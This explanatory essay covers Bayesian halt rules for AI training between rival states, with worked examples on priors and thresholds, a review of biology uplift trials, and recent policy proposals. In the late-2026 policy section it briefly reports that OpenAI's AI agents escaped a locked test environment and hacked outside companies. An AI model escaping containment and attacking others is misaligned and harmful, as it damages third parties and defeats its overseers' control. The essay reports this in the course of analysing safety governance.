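# Bayesian Halt Rules for AI Training and the Choice of Priors Among Rival States

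## What is a Bayesian halt rule, and why does the prior matter?

A halt rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the parties to an agreement must stop training AI models beyond some level. A Bayesian halt rule requires them to stop once the probability that a model gives dangerous help, for instance to someone trying to make a biological weapon, passes an agreed figure. The name comes from Bayes' theorem, which describes how new evidence should change a probability. No treaty contains such a rule, so the two-state cases below are illustrations.

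Suppose that two rival states, Blue and Green, have promised each other to stop training if their models become dangerous in this sense. Their scientists run a joint trial on a new model. People who had the model's help do somewhat better than people who did not, but the trial was small and the gap could be due to luck. Both governments read the same report and do the arithmetic correctly, but Blue's treats the result as noise and wants to keep training, while Green's treats it as a warning and wants training to stop.

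### One trial, two verdicts

The scientists have run an uplift trial, which randomly gives some people AI access and compares their success at a task with that of people without it. (Researchers ran one in a working biology laboratory in 2025.) Suppose 7 of 40 volunteers complete a laboratory procedure with the model, and 4 of another 40 complete it without the model. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, here 17.5% over 10%, or 1.75. A risk ratio of 1 means no uplift. Blue and Green agreed beforehand that a risk ratio of 2 would justify a halt.

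With so few volunteers, 1.75 is only a rough estimate of the model's real effect. To keep the calculation short, we assume that the model is either harmless (a true risk ratio of 1) or dangerous (a true risk ratio of 2), and that both states accept 10% as the true success rate without AI. A real analysis would let the ratio take any value and allow for error in the 10%.

The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be under each possible truth. If the model is dangerous, each volunteer who uses it has a 20% chance of success, and a group of 40 will produce exactly seven successes 15.13% of the time. If the model is harmless, that probability is 5.76%, so seven successes are about 2.6 times as probable with a dangerous model. These numbers come from the same arithmetic as coin tossing, and Blue and Green have no reason to dispute them.

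That is still not the probability that this model is dangerous. To get there, each state needs a prior, the probability it gave to danger before it saw the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior, the probability after the data:

Pr(dangerous | data) = Pr(data | dangerous) × Pr(dangerous) / Pr(data)

The vertical bar means "given", and the denominator is the overall probability of seven successes, whether the model is dangerous or harmless. Blue's prior is 10%, so if 10,000 models like this one went through the same trial, Blue would expect 1,000 to be dangerous, and 151 of those to show seven successes. Blue would expect 519 of the 9,000 harmless models to show seven successes by luck. Of the 670 models with this result, 151 are dangerous, so Blue's probability that this model is dangerous is 23%. Green's prior is 40%, so Green would expect seven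 successes from 605 of 4,000 dangerous models and 346 of 6,000 harmless ones. Green's probability that this model is dangerous is therefore 605 out of 951, or 64%.

If the agreement requires a halt above 50%, Green's figure triggers it and Blue's does not. With this trial result, any prior above about 28% leads to a halt. Both states agree that the result multiplies the odds of danger by 2.6, so their disagreement comes entirely from the priors they held before the trial.

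### The conventional alternative

A conventional rule uses only the new trial, not the prior, and is designed to limit false alarms. The parties find the smallest number of successes that a harmless model would reach in less than some small share of trials, usually 5%, and they halt only at that number or above. In the example, a harmless model produces eight or more successes in 4.2% of trials, so the parties would halt at eight successes but not at seven.

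| Successes among the 40 with AI | Blue's posterior (prior 10%) | Green's posterior (prior 40%) | Chance that a harmless model does this well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 44% | 20.6% |
| 7 | 23% | 64% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 40% | 80% | 4.2% |
| 9 | 60% | 90% | 1.5% |

Green would halt at seven successes, the conventional rule at eight and Blue at nine.

The conventional rule suits distrustful parties because they know the false-alarm rate before the trial starts and never have to negotiate over their beliefs about AI. This gives a state that fears a halt on a pretext some protection. But the rule doesn't limit missed dangers. In a trial of this size, a model that doubles the success rate would fall short of eight successes 44% of the time, and officials could easily mistake the missing alarm for proof of safety. A state that wanted to avoid a halt could therefore favor small trials.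 Larger trials miss fewer dangers, but they cost more and take longer. The parties could also reverse the rule, capping the rate of missed dangers and accepting more false alarms.

The 4.2% is the chance that a harmless model would produce a result this high. It is easily mistaken for the chance that a model with this result is harmless, which Blue would still put at 60% after eight successes.

A Bayesian rule gives the probability of danger, which is the quantity the parties care about. It can take in earlier trials and expert forecasts, and it can justify a halt on thin evidence when there was good reason for worry beforehand. However, someone has to supply the prior, and the method does not by itself cap false alarms. Under Green's prior, a harmless model would trigger a halt in 10% of trials, and a dangerous one would avoid a halt in 29%. Under Blue's prior, the figures are 1.5% and 59%.

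Even a rule that drops the prior can act as if it had one. In this example, the conventional cutoff of eight gives exactly the same verdicts as a Bayesian who halts above 50% and whose prior is between about 15% and 27%. Blue and Green could adopt the 5% convention as a compromise, and it might be a good one, but they would be settling on a position between their own without discussing whether it was the right one.

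### Where things stand in late 2026

Proposals to slow or stop AI training multiplied during 2026, and the main ones leave the probability unstated.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request that the US government help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement is a single sentence, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and its signatories want a way to slow development that others can verify. They left open when to use it. OpenAI's response was no more specific about timing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company as believing that the acceleration of AI "may be so high" at some point that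 the world will need to pace it.

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI made this decision itself, without a halt rule and after the breach had happened.

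Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out principles for American legislation in November. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block a model's release or training if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The outline has no numerical threshold for "unacceptable". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and adds that he thinks safe AI is possible: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is close to a halt rule, but it depends on Anthropic's own belief, and outsiders cannot tell how strong that belief would have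 to become.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, comes closest to setting a numerical trigger. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators who had examined the model, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer.

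The draft sets how large a harm must be before it counts, but a Bayesian halt rule must also set how probable that harm must be. The draft's phrase "foreseeable and imminent" leaves that probability to a judge. A judge who need not defer to anyone's assessment will also use his or her own prior, and never has to state it.

Much of the quarrel over the draft was about this missing number. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended a "meaningful standard" for courts while granting that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should block first and argue afterwards. This amounts to halting at a much lower probability. The argument is fair, since the right threshold depends on how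 much harm each kind of mistake would do, but it doesn't help us choose a prior.

Less information is available about the United States and China. The two governments agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military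 AI*, 2026). These accounts of the talks mention no danger level, no probability and no body to weigh evidence.

### Why honest states would start from different priors

Blue and Green could arrive at their priors of 10% and 40% in good faith. A prior sums up everything a state knew before the trial, and states know different things. One may have secret intelligence about a terrorist group's attempts to use chatbots. Another may have run a weapons program decades ago and learned how often trained scientists failed in the lab, which would make it doubt that written advice can help a novice much.

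They may also draw on different precedents. One official may expect little uplift because search engines and online textbooks made a great deal of biology available to anyone without an obvious wave of attacks, while another may expect more after watching AI models go from useless to expert in other fields within a year or two. Both comparisons are reasonable, and results from 80 volunteers cannot show which is better. Even deciding which earlier models count as "like this one" is a judgment call, and the example of 10,000 imaginary models depends on it.

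States may also argue for a prior because it serves their interests. A halt that depends on what models can do will usually bind the leading state first, because its models reach the danger level first. If the follower may keep training until its own models reach that level, the leader has a motive to argue for a low prior and the follower for a high one. If the halt stops both states at once, these motives reverse, because the leader keeps its lead and the follower loses its chance to catch up. But if the follower thinks it could train in secret, a halt becomes attractive to it again. A state's motive therefore depends on the terms of the agreement and on how well inspectors can check compliance.

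Some of this is already visible between Washington and Beijing. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the November summit left unresolved. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping those export controls, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese negotiator would easily see that this version of a slowdown is meant to preserve an American lead, and would have reason to wonder whether an American estimate of the danger served the same purpose.

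The suspicion is hard to dispel because nobody can inspect a prior. Inspectors can recount the volunteers who succeeded, but they cannot check whether Blue really believed 10% before the trial or believed 40% and wrote down 10%. Blue would submit the same number and do the same correct arithmetic in either case. Persistent shading would show up in a state's track record over hundreds of trials, but the parties to a halt agreement might have to decide after the first.

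## What have uplift trials found so far?

Blue and Green would find it easier to check trial data than each other's priors, but there isn't much of it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest uplift trial in a working laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

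### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The volunteers attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, in a fully equipped laboratory, on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials. They had goals but no instructions. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

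Seventy-six of the 153 participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in.

Parts of the design would suit states that distrust each other. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public program and random numbers from a "randomness beacon", a US National Institute of Standards and Technology service that publishes new ones at regular intervals. The team had registered in advance which numbers it would use, so nobody could reshuffle the groups until they got a split they liked, and an auditor could rerun the assignment. A rival of the United States might not trust an American beacon, but two states could combine their own random numbers,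 provided neither saw the other's before committing to its own.

The volunteers knew whether they had AI, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. The team also registered its statistical analysis plan before learning who had been in which group.

Other parts of the trial would probably have caused a dispute between rivals. After the last session but before the unblinding, the team cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the volunteers had received too little material to reach it. The reason was sound, but a state that feared a halt could easily have called the change unfair. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, paid for part of the work and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no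 authority over the design.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data fit both an AI model that cuts novices' chances of success by three quarters and one that more than doubles them. The interval contains both 1 (no uplift) and 2, Blue and Green's danger level. Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes with AI would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

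| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
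| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The results on individual tasks look a little better for AI. The group with AI had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and it finished growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. These comparisons overlap, because a person who gets far into a task is counted at every step they reach. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started and keep going, even if few finished.

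### A second estimate from the same volunteers

Nine successes across both groups were too few for a useful estimate, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model treats the tasks as related, so each task's results inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in volunteers' skill. For a typical task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its priors are right. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The probability of a ratio above 2, which Blue and Green would need, is necessarily lower.

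The same model can also estimate the effect on completing all three core tasks, and it gives 1.32, where the raw count gave 0.79. The volunteers and the outcome are the same, but the model includes the assumption that success at one task is evidence about success at the others. That's reasonable when the counts are this small, and Hong and colleagues chose this version of the model because itAppeared best of four at predicting held-out data. But they did the analysis after the fact. In a halt agreement, a state that disliked the result would accuse its rival of choosing the model to get it, so the parties would need to fix the model as well as the prior before the trial.

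Hong and colleagues describe their priors as "weakly informative", meant to keep the model's unknowns within "a reasonable range". Such a prior makes absurd values unlikely, such as a thousandfold uplift, and otherwise lets the data largely determine the estimates. Two governments would want to see the priors written out, but the paper does not print the formulas, though the analysis code is public. The four versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but they differed in structure, and comparing them did not test how much the priors mattered.

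### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks, so they needed about 75 people in each group. Forecasters surveyed separately also expected more successes, and more uplift, than the trial found. The largest error in the planning figures was for DNA assembly, where the expected success rate without AI was 58.5% and the actual rate was 18%.

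At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which means that AI doubles the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%, a risk ratio of nearly 1.9. The trial would therefore have missed an effect close to Blue and Green's danger level almost two times out of three. Its power was higher for larger effects, at 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

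The trial would have needed roughly 350 people per group, more than four times the original 75, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from a starting rate of 6.6%. Both figures come from the same standard formula.

It would be cheaper to measure a task that more people can complete. About half of the volunteers could grow cells, so the trial provides more information about cell growing than about the full sequence. But growing cells is not enough to build a virus. If Blue and Green based their rule on an easier task, they would get more precise estimates but would then have to argue about how relevant those estimates were to weapons.

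### Fourfold uplift at the computer

By contrast, another study published in February 2026 found that AI made novices more accurate. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

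The design was looser than in the laboratory. Ten people without a science background answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI, while 47 people with science and programming experience worked on the longer coding problems. There was no blinding, but chance or the volunteers' enthusiasm can't easily explain an effect this large.

Both results can hold because one study measured correct answers to questions and the other measured working samples in the lab. Practicing scientists seem to run into the same gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab.

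Novices' lack of bench skill explains why success was rare, but not why the risk ratio was so low, since it hurts both groups. Suppose that AI raised the share of novices with a sound plan from 20% to 80%, and that a quarter of the people with a sound plan succeeded at the bench. Success would rise from 5% to 20%, a risk ratio of 4. The laboratory result therefore suggests that AI didn't produce many more sound plans than the internet did, unless the people who owed their plans to AI were also much less skilled at the bench than the others with sound plans.

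One reason may be that the volunteers in the laboratory had more time. They had 156 hours to search, fail and try again, while the longest computer problems allowed 13 hours. They also had videos, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Another reason may be that the volunteers didn't use the models as well as they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often scored higher than novices working with it. A third possible reason is that some of the models' advice was wrong.

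### What the transcripts show

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND went back to the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA assembly task, in which volunteers had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting any lab work.

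More people in the AI group had the wrong materials or method than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Many of the 56, however, had requested several options that included the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of this group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

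The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the people with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway. But the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. This fits Hong and colleagues' earlier observation that volunteers with AI placed their first order for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones.

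The difference between the two obstacles matters for a halt rule because a better model can remove bad advice within months, whereas a lack of practical skill might hold novices back for much longer. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, doubt that practical skill is much of a barrier. They argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, and that only expert judgment, such as diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, takes years. The trial supports them in part, since 55% of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the team had expected. But only about 6% of all the volunteers completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that combining basic skills is harder than learning them one at a time.

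### Does a 2025 trial apply to a 2026 model?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled volunteers, and that they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift. We can't say how much more, because the transcript study tested the advice without a new group of novices, who would benefit only if they asked for good advice, recognized it and could carry it out.

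Some of the 2025 evidence should remain useful. The success rate without AI depends on novices, videos and textbooks, which change slowly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had a researcher among the trial's senior authors, notes that experts disagreed sharply about that rate before the trial. Researchers could use the measured rate to choose a sensible number of participants for a new trial.

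The estimate of what AI adds has gone out of date much faster. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Suppose Blue proposed the pooled estimate of 1.42 as the center of a prior for a model released this month. Green would rightly object that the volunteers had used models more than a year older. Medical statisticians have ways of discounting old data, but simple discounting only makes the old estimate less certain without moving its center. Here there is good reason to think the center has moved upward, and nobody has measured how far.

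Age alone is a poor guide, however, to whether a trial's results still apply. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model is highly capable in biology but shows no distinct step up from earlier models, so a trial of its predecessor might tell us a good deal about it. But this evidence comes from tests of the model's own answers, and the two studies from February show how far performance on such tests can be from success in the lab.

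Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, although Active Site has said it will repeat its study. Much of the newest testing has no human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. The safety documentation for GPT-6.2 includes a simulation of how much laboratory work the model can do on its own (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). These tests are quick to run on each new model, but they don't produce a risk ratio for people.

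Companies have run their own uplift trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in trials with novices on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic ran the trials, judged the results and chose the response itself. Zhang and colleagues add that some earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

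### Trials are slower than model releases

METR counted four frontier model launches during the laboratory trial. Volunteers in the AI group received two of the new models partway through, one of them only four days before the end, so the trial measured a changing mixture of models. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. A company, by contrast, typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

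Money is a smaller problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology test questions. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for the volunteers to use is fairly simple. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and this trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each new model in between. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. A rule about training has a similar problem, since the next model may be finished before results from the last one's trial are available. METR also suggests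 a continuous trial, in which new volunteers join as new models come out. This would save the time spent setting up each study, but each group of volunteers would still need weeks in the laboratory.

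## How does a probability threshold turn a trial result into a halt?

Under the Bayesian halt rule, the parties halt training after an uplift trial if Pr(RR > a | data) > c, where RR is the true risk ratio, a is the danger level and c is the probability threshold. Medicine already has rules of this form. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes a trial as successful if a drug's effect is sufficiently likely to exceed a set minimum.

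Apart from the prior, Blue and Green have to settle before the trial which outcome to measure, how much uplift is dangerous, and how probable that much uplift must be before they halt.

### From a risk ratio to a probability

In the example with 80 volunteers, the true risk ratio could only be 1 or 2. When it can take any positive value, statisticians usually work with its logarithm. On the log scale, a doubling (+0.69) and a halving (−0.69) are equally far from no effect (0), and the uncertainty around an estimate is closer to a normal distribution (a bell curve).

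If the prior and the likelihood are both normal, they combine easily. The precision of each is 1 divided by its variance, and the variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. Then:

posterior precision = prior precision + data precision

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × estimate) / posterior precision

The posterior mean is a weighted average that gives more weight to the more precise source. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) gives the same formulas for trials that compare a treated group with a control group.

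The 2025 laboratory trial illustrates the calculation, though nobody designed it for a halt rule. Its risk ratio for completing all three core tasks was 0.79, or −0.24 on the log scale. The 95% interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is 2.39 wide on that scale. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.61. A flat prior treats every value of the log risk ratio as equally plausible and has zero precision, so if the parties use one, the posterior has the trial's mean of −0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.61. The danger level of 2 is 0.69 on the log scale, about 1.52 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding it is about 6%. Blue and Green would therefore halt at a threshold of 5% but not at 10%.

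With only nine successes, the normal curve is a rough fit. Another common formula, based on the raw counts, gives a standard error of 0.65 and a probability of nearly 8%, so a treaty would have to specify which formula to use.

A second trial enters the calculation the same way, with the first trial's posterior as its prior. Suppose a repeat with four times the precision found a risk ratio of 2. With a flat prior, that result alone would give a 50% probability that the true ratio exceeds 2. Combining it with the 2025 result lowers the estimate to 1.66 and the probability to 25%. This assumes that both trials measured the same effect, which is doubtful if the second used newer models.

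A flat prior has odd consequences, although it sounds neutral. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) points out that a very wide prior puts nearly all its weight on effects far larger than anyone sees in practice. If the 2025 trial had found exactly the same success rate in both groups, with the same standard error, a flat prior would still have left a 13% probability that the true ratio was above 2. With a 10% threshold, Blue and Green would have to halt simply because the trial was small. Under this rule, unlike the conventional one, a state that wants to keep training would favor large trials.

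### Which outcome, and how much uplift?

The same arithmetic, applied to other outcomes from the 2025 trial, gives very different answers.

| Outcome | Observed risk ratio | Probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.5 | Exceeds 2 | Exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 53% | 25% | 4% |
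| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 15% | 6% | 1% |

With a danger level of 2 and a threshold of 10%, Blue and Green would halt if they had chosen virus production as their outcome and carry on if they had chosen the full sequence. At a danger level of 1.5, they would halt on either outcome. The pooled estimate for a typical task, 1.42, comes from a model with its own priors, and its interval implies a roughly 13% probability that the ratio exceeds 2. A state that could choose among these outcomes after seeing the data could often get the decision it wanted.

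The parties also have to decide whom to count. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures. AI's advantage in growing cells was just short of statistical significance among all 153, but it was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (80% against 63%). Counting everyone preserves the balance that random assignment created, though the results for those who stayed may better represent a determined terrorist.

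At least one company has published numbers for the danger level. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a bioweapon. People with Opus 4 averaged 63% on the grading rubric and those with only the internet averaged 25%, an uplift of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. These limits are ratios of average scores, so Blue and Green couldn't simply copy them into a rule about success rates.

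Anthropic has since changed another of its limits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's report acknowledges that its models may give such actors significant uplift, but concludes that they do not meet the new definition. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a rival state would hardly accept another party redefining the danger level once that party's models were close to it.

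### How the costs of error set the threshold

The probability threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let F be the cost of a needless halt, M the cost of a missed danger, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Continuing has an expected cost of p × M. Halting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

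halt if p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger and a needless halt are equally bad, c is 0.50. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, c is 0.10. On the 2025 result with a flat prior, a state would halt if it thought a missed danger was more than about 15 times as bad as a needless halt.

Zhou and Ji derive the same formula for drug trials, where the thresholds are usually high. In one of their examples, declaring a useless drug effective is 19 times as bad as missing a good one, so the threshold is 95%. Caution in medicine means withholding a drug until the evidence for it is strong. Because the cautious choice in a halt agreement is to stop, a party that fears a catastrophe will want to stop on much weaker evidence.

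Two states with the same prior can therefore disagree about whether to halt. Suppose Green accepted Blue's prior of 10%. After seven successes in 40, both would put the probability of danger at 23%. If Blue considers a missed danger and a needless halt equally bad, its threshold is 50% and it continues. If Green considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless halt, its threshold is 10% and it halts. Neither has made an error, since Blue may have the leading AI industry and more to lose from a pause, while Green may have crowded cities and weak hospitals.

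In this two-value example, multiplying M/F by nine has the same effect on the verdict as multiplying the prior odds of danger by nine. A state that made a concession on the prior could therefore undo it when negotiating c, so the parties would be wise to negotiate the two together.

The formula also treats a risk ratio of 2.1 as no worse than one of 20, and it assumes that a halt prevents all of the harm. If someone else would secretly train a similar model and cause half the harm anyway, the threshold in the nine-to-one case rises from 10% to 18%. Any treaty also involves several decision makers with different tolerances for risk, and Zhou and Ji warn that costs are hard to determine in that situation.

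AI companies have so far described their thresholds in words. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the line Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company applied stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic called this precautionary in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), since it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training. This amounts to a low value of c. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Without a numerical threshold, outsiders can't tell how much less clear the judgment would have to be before Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion.

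### Looking at the data more than once

Volunteers finish at different times, and a state that fears a dangerous model won't want to wait for the last of them. Suppose Green applies its rule (a prior of 40% and a halt above 50%) to the 40 volunteers with AI, and also checks after the first 20 finish. Four successes among those 20 are enough to trigger a halt, because they raise Green's probability of danger to 62%.

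Green calculates this 62% in the same way whether it had planned to stop at 20 or at 40. The decision to stop depends on the successes, which everyone can see. Once those are known, stopping is equally probable whether the model is dangerous or harmless, so the probability of stopping cancels out of Bayes' theorem. But Zhou and Ji note that if someone calls for an early analysis because of outside information about the effect, the timing is itself evidence. If Green called for one, Blue might reasonably wonder whether Green's intelligence service had learned something about the model.

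The extra look at the halfway point changes how often the rule goes wrong, because a chance result can now trigger an alarm at either look. It raises Green's rate of false alarms from 10% to 17% and lowers its rate of missed dangers from 29% to 23%.

In Zhou and Ji's calculations for a drug with no effect and a 95% threshold, the false positive rate rises from 5% with one look at the data to 17% with ten and 39% with a thousand. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, also found higher error rates in both case studies when they didn't adjust for the extra looks. They suggested that Bayesian trials might stop trying to control this rate at all, since the posterior remains valid. *Statistical significance and its critics* replies that the high error rate would still exist, even though the posterior would not reflect it.

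For two distrustful states, the share of alarms that are true is a more useful figure. If Green is right that 40% of models are dangerous, 83% of its alarms are true with one look and 75% with two. If Blue is right that only 10% are dangerous, 44% of Green's alarms are true with one look and 33% with two. Blue would therefore expect most of Green's alarms to be false, especially with a second look. Massonnaud and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated drug trials. When a reviewer was much more skeptical than the trial's designers, the odds that a positive verdict was right were 19 to 1 with a single analysis and 2.8 to 1 with a hundred. The odds also fell when the reviewer and designers shared a prior, but from a much higher starting point.

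Zhou and Ji prove that if the prior matches the true frequency of effects, the share of alarms that are false cannot exceed 1 − c for a threshold of c, however often anyone checks the results. Green's 50% threshold would therefore produce at most one false alarm for every true one. But the guarantee depends on the prior being right, which Blue disputes.

One remedy is to raise the threshold. For five looks, Massonnaud and colleagues had to raise it from 95% to 98.3% to keep false positives at 5%, and the largest possible trial grew from 500 participants to 627. When the drug worked, the average trial still ended sooner, after 394 participants. Going beyond ten looks did not reduce that number further. In a halt agreement, however, a higher threshold would no longer match the costs the parties agreed on. Allowing a few looks on fixed dates would be simpler, so that neither side could demand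 another after a week of favorable results.

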